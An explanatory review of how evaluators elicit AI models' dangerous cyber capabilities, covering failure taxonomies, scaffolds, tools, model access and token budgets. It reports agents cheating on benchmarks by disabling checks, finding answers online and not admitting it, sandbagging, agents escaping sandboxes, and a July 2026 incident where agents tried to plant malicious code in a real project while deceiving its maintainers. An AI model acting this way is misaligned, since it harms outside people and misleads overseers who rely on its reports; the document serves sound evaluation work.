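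An attacker who tries ten prompts on one target would benefit from a lucky one, but this advantage comes from having ten attempts. Evaluators can measure it by allowing ten attempts at each new task and reporting that they did so, rather than by counting the lucky prompt.

### Which failures more work would fix

The model will probably fail some of the final tasks, however carefully the evaluators tune the setup. The evaluators then have to decide which failures reflect the limits of its ability and which a competent user could easily prevent. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, proposed a way to do this in 2024.

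METR called a failure "spurious" if a bug fix, a little training or a modest improvement to the scaffold would remove it on almost any task. Examples included a program that accidentally cut off the end of the task's instructions, refusals, and an agent that submitted its answer unchecked with most of its budget unspent. Because an attacker could probably fix these problems too, METR allowed evaluators to repair the fault and repeat the run, correct it and let the agent continue, or count the run as a success.

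A "real" failure had no obvious fix, such as when a model misunderstood a difficult technical idea. Evaluators were supposed to try to reduce these failures on the practice tasks, but they had to accept any that occurred in the final test.

Some faults were easy to correct on one task, but the correction worsened performance on others. For example, an agent may check every step so carefully that it runs out of budget. Telling it to hurry would help on that task but might cause careless mistakes on others. METR called these failures "tradeoffs" and let evaluators choose whether to correct them in the final test or only during practice.

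METR also suggested that evaluators could stop tuning after fixing the spurious failures and working on the five most important causes of failure, if new kinds of failure then began to appear. They were to explain in writing every final run that fell short of the best possible score, so that an outsider could check how they had classified it.

Evaluators who repair faults during the final test have some freedom to shape the result. If a model succeeds half the time and its evaluators rerun only the failures once, 75% of the tasks will end in success. It is fairer to rerun every attempt that the fault could have affected, including the successes. METR was more worried that a developer wanting a reassuring result would discard runs until the score fell. It advised treating a significant drop in the score after exclusions or reruns as evidence of gaming.

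METR presented these guidelines as informed guesses and had not yet used them in a complete evaluation. Which failures count as spurious and which as real also changes as models and software improve. In 2024 METR counted forgetting the goal and struggling to use earlier information as real limitations, but an agent that completes a 32-step attack has overcome much of both.

### How the published guides differ

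METR wanted to estimate what a model could do with a moderate amount of further work, without making evaluators do all of that work first. The AI Security Institute's checklist guides its own researchers, who use elicitation to study cyber attacks, autonomous systems and criminal misuse. It covers prompts, scaffolds and tools. The institute treats the more intuitive parts of elicitation as evolving norms, so a researcher could complete the whole checklist and still do a poor job.

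NIST AI 800-2, the American counterpart, covers automated benchmarks, which are sets of tasks scored by a program or another model. It uses the term "performance optimisation" instead of elicitation. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced it as an initial public draft in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. No final version appears to have followed. The draft has sections on choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. Its main audience is technical staff at organisations that develop, use or test AI, so much of its advice applies to choosing a product as well as to testing for dangerous capabilities.

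One response to the draft, *NIST benchmark reliability*, argues that evaluators should make reliability an objective in its own right, alongside accuracy. Evaluators testing for misuse should not treat low reliability as proof of safety, because a model that works only one time in five may be useless to a business but good enough for an attacker who can try again unnoticed.

The International Network built on the American draft and added advice for third-party evaluators, particularly on elicitation. It recommends that they bring out a model's ability to the level their question requires, which could be ordinary use or the best achievable performance.

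The Network's guidance covers automated question sets but not agent tests, human uplift studies, assessments that need expert judgement, or attacks on safeguards. Many of its practices also suit agents, but it refers readers elsewhere for how to design scaffolds and isolated test environments. The Network will pay particular attention to agents in its next round of work, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

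### Where expertise enters

A good elicitation team needs to know the model, the agent software and the field it is testing. Few people know all three well, and a team that lacks knowledge of one will make mistakes typical of that gap.

Evaluators who know the model can tell when it is behaving oddly. They know which instructions it follows well, how much reasoning it needs and what its refusals look like. Without that knowledge, a team may reuse a prompt that suited an older model, or fail to notice that the host is serving a degraded version, and so report a low score for a capable model. The team may also overestimate the model by crediting it with solving a problem whose published answer it has memorised.

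Agent software needs engineers to make the tools work, stop the agent from losing important information during a long task, and keep it away from real systems. Without them, a team's results may reflect bugs in its software rather than the model's abilities. When the AI Security Institute released its Engineering Playbook in June 2026, it wrote that every team attempting serious evaluation builds much of this infrastructure from scratch and rarely documents it. Apollo Research, another organisation that tests AI models, replaced its own evaluation software with the institute's free toolkit, Inspect, after a three-month trial. It said that some of Inspect's features would have taken it months to build.

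Subject experts can tell whether an answer is right, and whether a failed run came close to succeeding or had no chance. According to the AI Security Institute, attackers also differ in whether they know enough about the subject to write effective prompts and judge the answers. A team of machine-learning engineers with no biologist could overstate the danger by accepting a polished but useless laboratory plan, or could reject an unfamiliar method that would work. A team running a security evaluation without a security specialist might spend a week improving prompts for a task whose difficulty is unrelated to real attacks.

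METR's guidelines suggest that an attentive person with no special knowledge of the subject should be able to spot a spurious behavioural failure, such as an agent waiting for a human who isn't there. Judging whether the agent misunderstood a technical idea often takes an expert. A team that has only a few hours of an expert's time should therefore have other people fix the obvious faults first.

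Too much help from an expert can also distort the test. Instructions on how the tools work would help any agent on any task, but an instruction that names the likely flaw in the target gives the model part of the answer. The score then reflects the expert's skill as well as the model's. That may be the right thing to measure if the attacker is an expert, but it is weak evidence of what a novice could do with the model or what an agent could do alone.

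### One setup for all models, or the best setup for each

Evaluators often want to compare a new model with older or rival ones. Giving every model the same prompt, tools and settings can distort the comparison, because any one setup will suit some models better than others. For example, two hypothetical models might solve 60% and 40% of the tasks with a shared prompt, but 62% and 58% after separate tuning. The gap is wide with the shared prompt because that prompt happens to suit the first model, but an attacker who could tune either model would find them almost equally useful.

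Separate tuning can also be unfair. If a team spends a month tuning its favourite model and an afternoon tuning a rival, part of the difference in scores will come from the team's effort. A developer might also put more work into tuning a model it wants to advertise than into tuning one for a test that could delay a release.

The International Network resolves part of this conflict by separating how a model produces its answers from how evaluators score them. Evaluators must score every model with the same criteria and graders. They may vary the prompts and settings when they want to find out what each model can do, but should keep them fixed when testing whether a particular prompt works better on one model than on another.

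This rule keeps evaluators from grading one model more generously than another, but it doesn't specify how much tuning each model should get. Evaluators could spend the same number of hours on every model, which makes the comparison fairer. They could also keep working on each model until further work stops helping, which comes closer to each model's best performance but can take far more resources for some models than for others. According to the AI Security Institute's summary of its advice, France's AI evaluation institute recommends that evaluators with limited resources first establish which decision the test will inform and what result would change it. It recommends that they then begin with light tests and investigate further only where those find something.

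Publishing both the shared baseline and the tuned score would let readers compare models under the same conditions and see how much each one gained from tuning. A model that gained 30 points in a week of work probably deserves more suspicion than one that gained two, because other people may find further improvements.

Most published benchmark results don't include enough detail to reproduce them. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, examined more than 100,000 results from 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. They grouped the results by model, benchmark and measure, and found that 96.5% of these combinations lacked at least one basic item needed for reproduction, such as a prompting or generation setting. Where more than one organisation had reported a score for the same measure, the scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. These figures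 cover AI benchmarks in general and may differ for dangerous-capability tests. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's abilities is only a claim about a test configuration if it omits how the evaluators elicited those abilities.

Full disclosure could do harm, though. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that methods for bringing out more dangerous abilities may be sensitive to share. Canada's AI safety institute suggests stating a test's purpose and method clearly while withholding sensitive material, such as hazardous datasets and details of how to defeat safeguards. An evaluator can usually report the number of prompts tried, the hours spent and the gain over the baseline without publishing the prompts.

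### No procedure finds the ceiling

A team can follow all of this advice and still miss a better method. If its last ten ideas brought no improvement, that is evidence only about those ideas and perhaps similar ones. A model might also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging, and a good setup alone won't necessarily reveal it.

METR proposed a check in which evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and another team then tries to find one. If the second team quickly raises the score, the first result was too low. Confidence in the result should grow if several capable teams fail, particularly if they use different methods.

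### What outside evaluators can reach

A developer's own staff can usually modify the model and consult the people who trained it, while outsiders depend on what the developer lets them use. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three levels of model access:

| Access | What evaluators can do | What it adds to a test |
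|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send requests and read the answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | They can find dangerous abilities before release, especially if the developer turns off refusals |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal data, such as the probabilities of possible next words | They can measure performance with less random variation |
| White-box | Examine all of the model's internal workings and train it further | They can search for hidden abilities and train the model on the task |

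Outsiders who can test only the public product are at a disadvantage. Safeguards may hide what the model can do, and request limits may prevent them from repeating a test often enough. They also can't start testing until the model is released, when attackers can use it too.

Outside evaluators need information as well as access to the model. If they don't know whether the developer tested a specially trained version, they can't tell why their score differs from the developer's. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers share internal test results, details of the safeguards and, at the higher levels of access, more about how they built the model. Reading the model's reasoning can also help outside evaluators tell whether it refused a task or was unable to do it.

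Time is often the main constraint on evaluators. Apollo Research and the AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, far less than the 20 business days that the EU Code of Practice suggests for most evaluations. A week may be enough to run an existing set of questions, but it leaves little time to read transcripts, fix and tune the setup, and repeat the final test. Failing to find a dangerous ability in that week would be weak evidence that the model lacked it.

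The Code requires companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means in practice. In Charnock and colleagues' unofficial reading, black-box access with little information may suit a minor update, while a model with far greater abilities may call for white-box access and comprehensive information.

Wider access carries risks for developers. An evaluator could leak trade secrets, or misuse a version of the model that doesn't refuse harmful requests. Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage these risks with measures such as temporary accounts, activity records and interfaces that let outsiders study a model without receiving its parameters. These measures take staff time to set up, and some companies may not have people with the right experience to spare.

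## Tools, agent software and internet access

An outside team with full access to a model can still get a low score from it if they give it no tools. In a chat window, a model can only give advice. With a command line it can try the advice out, and with an internet connection it can look up what it doesn't know. These tools bring the test conditions closer to an attacker's, but they can also let the model score points without the skill being tested and reach computers outside the test.

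### How a scaffold works

A language model produces only text, so other software, called a scaffold, has to turn some of that text into actions. At the start of an attempt, the scaffold sends the model its task and a list of tools, with the format for requesting each one. The model replies with a request, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The scaffold runs the command, usually inside a virtual machine that isolates the agent from the evaluator's other systems. It adds the output to a record of the attempt and sends the record to the model, which proposes its next action. This continues until the model submits an answer, ends the attempt without one, or reaches a limit on time, turns or tokens.

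This record, which grows with every command, is the model's only source of information about its earlier steps. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When the window is nearly full, many scaffolds have a model summarise the older part of the record, then replace that part with the summary. The agent can then continue, but it may lose details, such as a file name from two hours earlier.

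*Feyospace-v1* (2026), a technical report on models trained for cybersecurity, gives the settings of one such scaffold. The researchers ran their models in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with a context window of 262,144 tokens. The software condensed the history once it filled 90% of the window, or about 236,000 tokens. The agent had no turn limit, but each request to the model timed out after 15 minutes and the whole run after four hours.

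Small faults in tools and agent software can lower a model's score. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes cyber tests that members of the International Network ran on two open models, called Model E and Model F. The agents sometimes called tools by the wrong names or looked for files in the wrong folders. The scaffold also cut off tool outputs that were too long to display, including 7.4% of Model E's Python outputs and 1.7% of Model F's. In 28.9% of its runs, Model E made exactly the same tool call at least three times in a row. A scaffold that detected the repetition and prompted the model to try something else might have helped some of those runs succeed.

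### What each tool adds

A command line lets a model run ordinary programs. The model can read and change files, install software and use existing security tools, so it doesn't have to recreate what other people have already automated. If a command fails, the error message often shows why, and the model can correct its mistake.

A code interpreter runs programs that the model writes, usually in Python. This helps with calculations, large amounts of data and tasks that no existing program can do. It overlaps a good deal with a command line, since an agent can usually start Python from a command line and run commands from a Python program.

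Web access lets a model read documentation, download software and learn about flaws that became public after its training ended. Almost any attacker has this access. But some evaluation tasks and their solutions are also public, so a model with web access could look up the answers.

Evaluators can also run several copies of a model in parallel. One copy may divide the work among the others and combine their results, or the copies may check one another. Dividing the work saves time when the parts are independent, such as when copies search different sections of a large program. Running more copies also multiplies the computing power needed, and a copy that receives only part of the problem may lack the information to solve it.

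### The same model with different tools

Giving a model suitable tools for the first time can greatly change its score, as a new scaffold did for GPT-4 Turbo in the CyberSecEval 2 example. In 2023, Tom Davidson and colleagues compared such gains on a common scale by estimating how much more training compute would have improved benchmark scores by the same amount. Their estimates often fell in the five- to twentyfold range mentioned earlier, and covered prompting methods and other enhancements as well as tools.

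That figure is for 2023 models, most of which had little training in using tools. Developers now train models to work as agents, so evaluators receive models that already have part of the gain a scaffold once supplied, and there is no reason to expect the same multiplier today.

The joint exercise tested how agents perform when they lose a tool. The evaluators used the 40 CTF challenges in the Cybench benchmark and 79 easier tasks from another benchmark, Intercode. Agents had the same ten attempts and token budget as in the test by Dubois and colleagues. With the standard setup, both models solved more than half of the Intercode tasks but only about a tenth of the Cybench challenges. The evaluators then removed either the command-line tools or the Python tool and kept everything else the same.

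Success rates fell slightly when agents lost the Python tool or the command line, most of all for Model E without a command line, but Seah and colleagues found no statistically significant effect from removing either tool. Without the Python tool, however, Model E used 13 times as many extra tokens on Intercode, and Model F used 120 times as many. With a smaller token budget, losing the tool could have turned successes into failures.

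The agents coped because the evaluators had removed only the scaffold's direct route to each tool. The command line and Python both remained on the machine, and the agents soon found they could use one to do the other's work. The exercise is good evidence that capable agents can work around an inconvenient setup, but very weak evidence about what they could do without a command line or Python at all. Seah and colleagues suggest removing the programs themselves next time. The instructions also still listed the missing tool, so agents wasted some calls on it, which may explain part of the extra token use.

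The transcripts suggest a more serious handicap. An automated scan of the Intercode runs flagged failed attempts to reach the internet in almost all of the roughly 40 hard tasks, but in very few of the easy ones. Missing applications followed a similar pattern. The hard tasks may have been hard partly because the agents couldn't get the software they tried to use. Or the agents may have looked for outside help only after they got stuck. Evaluators could tell these explanations apart by installing the missing software and running the tasks again.

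The choice of scaffold can affect evaluation results even when the tools don't. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) gave six leading models the same safety questions directly and through three scaffolds, and scored 60,112 answers. One scaffold had the model alternate between reasoning and acting, and another used several agents. Each lowered the average safety score by less than one percentage point. The third, called map-reduce, split each question among several workers and combined their answers. It lowered the average score by 7.3 points, mainly because it usually dropped the answer options when it divided a multiple-choice question, so the workers were answering a different kind of question.

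Some individual models showed much larger effects than the averages. On questions that test whether a model flatters its user, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Gringras measured flattery, bias, truthfulness and excessive refusals, not the ability to do harm, so these numbers don't apply to cyberattacks. The same problem could affect any test in which software divides a task and the evaluator doesn't check what each worker receives.

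In both experiments, the choice of benchmark mattered more than the tools or scaffold. This should give evaluators little reassurance, because Seah and colleagues compared near-equivalent routes to the same programs, and the GPT-4 Turbo comparison involved a scaffold that another team had built to help the model find flaws. Replacing a poor setup with a good one may change results drastically, even if switching between adequate setups changes little.

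### What a test without tools can show

A test in a chat window can measure a model's knowledge, how accurately it explains a method and whether it can find mistakes in someone else's plan. These abilities matter when a person would carry out the steps. For example, a would-be weapon maker has to do much of the physical work in a laboratory, so much of the model's contribution depends on the quality of its advice. Such tests are also cheap enough to repeat for every new version of a model.

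Question-and-answer tests can't show whether a model could carry out a task itself. An agent has to notice that a step has failed, work out why and keep track of its progress for hours. A model that answers questions about a task well may still fail at the first command when it attempts the task.

The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a coding model from Meta, pairs tests of cybersecurity knowledge with CTF challenges. In some of the challenges, the model described the necessary steps in general terms instead of using its tools to perform them. Such a description might earn partial credit in a written exam, but it doesn't produce a flag. It also doesn't prove that the model was unable to perform the steps. Under METR's guidelines, the failure would count as spurious if a firmer instruction would have made the model use its tools.

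Even the CTF challenges were far from a realistic test of one danger in Meta's safety framework, the automated takeover of a well-protected corporate network. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* acknowledges that its tests had no realistic network layout, identity systems or security controls, and that many real tasks require an agent to combine several specialised tools.

A poor result without tools is not strong evidence of safety. A model that can't recall the details of a software flaw may find them in seconds with web access. A knowledge test can rule out an ability only if the agent couldn't easily look up or compute the answers.

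### Whether to rate the model or the whole system

If a scaffold can change a result this much, a score for "the model" may be misleading. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that testing models in isolation "materially understates the risk", and that the unit of risk is increasingly the model together with its scaffold, tools and degree of autonomy. Booz Allen, an American consulting firm, tested 18 American and Chinese models as autonomous attackers and ranked them on its Cyber Weapon Index.

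Half of a model's score depends on how well it finds flaws in compiled programs without seeing the source code. The other half depends on how far it gets through the seven stages of an intrusion into a realistic company network, starting both with and without login details. The firm awarded points according to the network's own logs, so a model could not gain credit by falsely reporting success. Claude Mythos came first with an average of 80, scoring 74 on the first part and 86 on the second. All but one of the models broke into the network, and four gained full control of its central accounts system. The firm credits only one model with completing all seven stages. A later addendum with newer models supersedes some of these rankings.

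Booz Allen sells cyber and AI services to the US government, so it would benefit if officials accepted the report's call for the United States to speed up its work on AI for attack and defence. The report's claim that scaffolds can "dramatically amplify" a model's abilities fits the evidence from GPT-4 Turbo, but the index isn't well suited to proving it. The formula averages two scores and has no separate term for the scaffold, so a score of 80 doesn't show how much the software contributed. To find out, evaluators would have to run the same model through several scaffolds.

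Rating the whole system makes sense for a buyer or a defender, who will encounter a particular model running in particular software. It is harder for a developer deciding whether to release a model, because the developer would have to specify which scaffold the rating is based on and, as Redwood recommends, repeat the test as scaffolds improve.

Published comparisons often mix the two approaches. *Feyospace-v1* tested its own models and other open ones in the same Claude Code setup, but took the scores of closed models from their developers. A gap between an open and a closed model in such a comparison could come from the models, the scaffolds or both. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), a review of the field, warns that the major cyber benchmarks are not directly comparable because they differ in tasks, scaffolds and definitions of success.

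### How tools can inflate a score

Better tools should raise a score by letting a model use more of its ability, but they can also raise it by giving the model a way around the task. In 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the U.S. AI Safety Institute, searched its old transcripts for such workarounds. It used an AI tool to flag suspicious runs, and people then checked each apparent success.

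Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, count a run as cheating if the model exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluators built it, in a way that undermines the measurement. The definition doesn't depend on whether the model meant to deceive anyone. They report these minimum rates:

| Benchmark | What agents did | Share of all runs that succeeded this way |
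|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Found flags or walkthroughs online | At least 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | Looked up later versions of the code | At least 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks in order to pass the scoring tests | At least 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (known software flaws), CAISI's internal version | Crashed the server without using the intended flaw | At least 4.8% |

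On Cybench, CAISI found three such successes by GPT-5 and one by o3, both OpenAI models, and none by the older or less capable models in its logs. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 looked up newer code in two tasks, and o4-mini passed five tasks with changes that satisfied the tests but wouldn't have properly fixed the software. At least five models bypassed the intended flaws in CVE-Bench, and several exploited the same weak tasks.

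Disconnecting the internet would have prevented only some of this. In one case, someone had accidentally left a Cybench flag in a configuration file that the agents could read. Agents also tried many tricks that never worked. For instance, every model in the Cybench logs tried to guess a flag on at least one task.

Whether a shortcut invalidates a score depends on what the evaluator wants to know. CVE-Bench is supposed to measure whether a model can exploit a specific flaw, so crashing the website another way is little evidence of that ability, even though an attacker who wants the site offline doesn't care which flaw brings it down. Looking up documentation is part of normal hacking, but using a walkthrough of the exact challenge is not, because no attacker would have one for a company's private network.

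More recent audits have found far more cheating. In the July 2026 study by the AI Security Institute (AISI), every model examined for cheating tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, with no clear link between a model's ability and how often it cheated.

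*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) found even more cheating. Dreadnode, the security company that published it, gave 22 models 23 cyber tasks. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average but only 26.1% of the time without cheating, so 37.1% of the passes involved cheating. Those passes made up about 15% of all runs, roughly fifty times the rate that CAISI found on Cybench. Part of the gap is probably due to Dreadnode's newer models, since CAISI's logs included much older ones. CAISI also used different tasks and presented its figures as minimums, so the two rates don't measure a trend.

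CAISI recommends three remedies. Evaluators should review transcripts, using AI tools to cover large numbers of runs. They should close loopholes in the tasks and tell the model clearly what it may not do. Benchmark maintainers should agree on which tools and resources each benchmark permits, because two laboratories can't compare scores if only one allows web searches. CAISI planned to adopt an updated version of CVE-Bench that closed several loopholes.

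Clear rules reduce cheating but don't eliminate it. Kouremetis told the models to solve the tasks legitimately, and in a stricter version also listed the forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5% under the strictest instructions, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and some activity shifted from web searches to probing the test's infrastructure. Four models apparently cheated more after a warning, although chance could explain some of those increases because there was only one run per model, task and instruction.

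Asking the models afterwards whether they cheated isn't a dependable check either. AISI found that they did not reliably admit to it and often didn't mention it in their written reasoning, so evaluators have to look at what the agents did.

A run that involved cheating is also hard to score. Evaluators who count it as a success may credit the model with a skill it lacks, but counting it as a failure may miss a skill it has, since a model that found the answer online might have solved the task without looking it up. Running the task again with the shortcut removed would usually show whether the model has the skill.

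### The UK incident

In July 2026, agents in one of the AI Security Institute's (AISI) cyber tests acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes the test, a comparison of two cyber ranges in which seven models made 122 attempts. The institute had switched off the developers' cyber safeguards and given the agents the open internet access an attacker would have.

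In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the scope of the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and to deceive real people in the process. A human maintainer rejected the code. The institute's security team noticed unusual network traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within about an hour. The investigation found no evidence of resulting harm.

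The agents used a connection that the institute had given them for downloading tools, and had not broken out of their virtual machines. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task appear unsolvable within the permitted scope, which may have pushed the agent towards other routes. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed. Nobody had told them to leave outsiders alone, because this had not seemed necessary for models with alignment training.

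The figures can't support a precise estimate of how often this would happen elsewhere. If one run accounts for both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions, then Mythos 5 went out of scope in nine of its 43 runs, or about 21%. But a single agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort. That agent also left material online that later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent. This affects scoring as well as safety, because an earlier agent's work might improve a later agent's score. AISI also could not establish when the agents understood that they were affecting the real world.

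The AI Security Institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and committed to controlling internet access more tightly, monitoring evaluations as they ran, and reconsidering how it designed the tests and their environments. Evaluators now have to justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default. The institute finished the first phase of this work with help from the National Cyber Security Centre and announced on 1 October 2026 that it could resume most of its evaluations.

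Other organisations had similar trouble that summer. According to WDEZ, an American radio station, Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July, attributed them to a configuration error in another company's test environment, and paused external cyber evaluations of its unreleased models for several weeks. OpenAI had reported an incident three days earlier. Paubox's *AI Safety Institute discloses cases of models acting without authorization* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models found a way onto the internet from an isolated cyber test, then identified the AI company Hugging Face as a likely source of information about the benchmark. Booz Allen describes what followed as an intrusion into another organisation's working network. If the models were looking for benchmark answers, the intrusion was an attempt to cheat as well as a failure of containment.

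### Realism against containment

An evaluator who wants to know what an attacker could do has good reason to allow internet access. With access, however, the agent may find the solution online or harm someone outside the test. Blocking access reduces both risks but can make a capable agent look weak, particularly if it then lacks software that any attacker could quickly download.

Some of this conflict comes from reusing public challenges. If evaluators write new tasks and keep them private, there are no walkthroughs to find, so web access is less likely to distort the score, but the risk to outsiders is unchanged. To reduce that risk, evaluators can put approved software and documentation on a local server, or allow connections only to a short list of sites. An agent would then have most of what it needs for ordinary technical work, but it couldn't discover useful sources that the evaluators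 hadn't thought of.

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October 2026, describes a move to offline environments for training and testing its most advanced models. The company also had its strongest models attack those environments, and the models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. Evaluators therefore can't assume that an agent is contained just because nobody gave it a connection. Containment also becomes harder as models become more capable, and the most capable models are the ones evaluators most need to test.

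Isolation can also affect behaviour, because an agent that recognises it is being tested may act differently than it would for an attacker. In April 2026, AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite the institute's countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name and inferred who was operating it.

Attacks that depend on deceiving people are the hardest to test. If evaluators forbid an agent to contact anyone, they learn nothing about an ability that real attackers use constantly. They can instead simulate the people and organisations involved, as the institute did after its incident. It reported in September that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on simulated software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models. A simulated maintainer may be easier or harder to fool than a real one, so the result is better evidence of what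 the model will attempt than of how often it would succeed.

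## Token budgets, time and repeated attempts

An agent with good tools and a secure environment to use them in can still fail because the evaluator stops it too soon. Every test needs some limit, since computing costs money and a stuck agent may repeat itself for hours. But when an agent runs out of budget, the evaluator normally records a failure, whether the agent was lost or one command from finishing.

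Evaluators limit runs in four main ways, often using more than one at once:

| Limit | What it counts | What can distort a comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Text the model reads and writes | Some evaluators count text the model re-reads, and others may not |
| Turns | Rounds in which the model requests an action and gets a result | One turn may hold a single command or a long program |
| Time | Hours on the clock | A slow server or tool uses up the time |
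| Money | The provider's charges | Prices differ between models and change over time |

A low token limit affects long tasks most, and real intrusions are usually long. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) compares the time a skilled person takes on each of 289 cyber and software tasks with the fewest tokens any tested agent needed to solve it. Tasks that take a person ten times as long needed roughly five to ten times as many tokens. Individual tasks vary a lot around this trend, but a low limit can prevent agents from solving the long tasks in a test while barely affecting their results on the short ones.

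An agent's costs can rise because it takes on larger tasks, which a person would also charge more to do, or because it spends more on tasks of the same size. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* warns against confusing the two. An attacker might find $100 of computing cheap if it replaces a week of an expert's work, but expensive if it replaces ten minutes.

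### The study with Irregular

Until late 2025, evaluators had some reason to keep limits low. Many models lost track of what they had done, couldn't recover from mistakes and planned badly over long periods, so a larger budget mostly led to more failures. In March 2026, AISI and Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, published evidence that this had changed.

AISI and Irregular each ran some of their private cyber tasks on models released up to and including November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both condensed the agent's history during long attempts.

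Older and newer models both solved more tasks with larger budgets, but the newer ones gained more and made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allowed. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that the models could not solve them.

Individual runs were not very expensive. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that its runs cost about $10 on average and never reached $60. Irregular's average costs ranged from under $1 for easier challenges to $20 for most hard ones, with a few approaching $100. The total adds up because evaluators need many tasks and several attempts at each. At $10 a run, ten attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost $10,000.

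The two organisations tested only cyber tasks, and they could not measure exactly how much of the gain came from the models rather than the scaffolds. But newer models gained more than older ones in the same type of scaffold, which suggests that the models account for a good part of the gain. The samples were large enough to show that success rises with budget but too small to give precise success rates, so the curves could shift with more runs.

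### What each doubling buys

AISI found that success grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget, which means that each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. If a model has success rate s₀ at budget B₀, its rate at a larger budget B is approximately

s = s₀ + g × log₂(B ÷ B₀),

where g is the gain from one doubling.

To show why token budgets matter, AISI gives a hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. That is a 25-fold increase in budget, or about 4.6 doublings, so the success rate rises by an average of about 5.4 percentage points per doubling. At that rate, the model would succeed about 10% of the time at 4 million tokens, 16% at 8 million, 21% at 16 million and 27% at 32 million.

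Raising the budget from 16 million to 32 million tokens produces the same gain as raising it from 2 million to 4 million, but uses eight times as many additional tokens. On this trend line, a 50% success rate would take about 650 million tokens. If a developer had promised stronger safeguards at a 20% success rate, a test at 2 million tokens would have fallen well short of that threshold, though an attacker could reach it by spending perhaps a few dollars more per attempt.

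The formula can't hold at every token budget. In this example, it gives a negative success rate at 1 million tokens and would eventually exceed 100% as the budget grows. It is safest to use it only between budgets that evaluators have tested. AISI is working on ways to forecast the results of large runs from smaller ones but still lists this as an open question.

The low end of such a curve may be inaccurate because evaluators usually don't test small budgets separately. They run an agent once with a large budget, note when it succeeds, and count every smaller budget as a failure. An agent that knows it has only 2 million tokens may work differently from one that expects 50 million, just as a person plans differently for a day's work than for a week's. In a review of ways to measure agents, METR (2026) therefore recommends telling both agents and people their budget and how the evaluator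 will score them.

### The Last Ones

The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, is the clearest published example of how token budget affects an agent's performance on a long attack. The agent's goal is to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database on a network of several connected machines. It has to explore the network, exploit weaknesses, obtain login details, move between machines and work out how unfamiliar software operates. The designers divided the attack into 32 steps, grouped into 9 milestones, so that an agent that doesn't finish still gets credit for partial progress. The agent starts with access to the network and standard security tools, and it faces no active defenders.

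*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on this range, from GPT-4o (August 2024) to Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). With a budget of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps and Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens brought gains of up to 59%.

That percentage appears to be relative to the number of steps at the lower budget. A 59% increase on 9.8 steps gives about 15.6, close to the average of 16 that AISI later reported for Opus 4.6. On that reading, increasing the budget tenfold added about six steps, while eighteen months of model development had added about eight.

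An attacker needs no particular technical skill to get the extra steps, because raising a token limit, unlike building a better scaffold, only means changing a setting and paying a larger bill. McFadyen and colleagues (discussed below) list a cost limit of about $80 for runs on this range. Evaluators who use a small budget to represent a novice should therefore have a reason to assume the novice couldn't spend more. The novice would still need agent software and a model that doesn't refuse.

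The number of steps completed is an imperfect measure of progress because some steps take longer than others. The best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps (69%), but those steps represented only about 6 of the 14 hours that Folkerts and colleagues estimated an expert would need. AISI has since estimated 20 hours for the whole range.

Folkerts and colleagues saw no plateau up to 100 million tokens. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) later found that three of five models were still improving at that limit. The other two had levelled off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 probably because the rest of the attack was too hard for it, and Mythos Preview because it was already completing most of the steps. Some high-budget results also rest on few runs. For three older models, AISI had about 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only 5 up to 100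 million.

### Where more budget helps less

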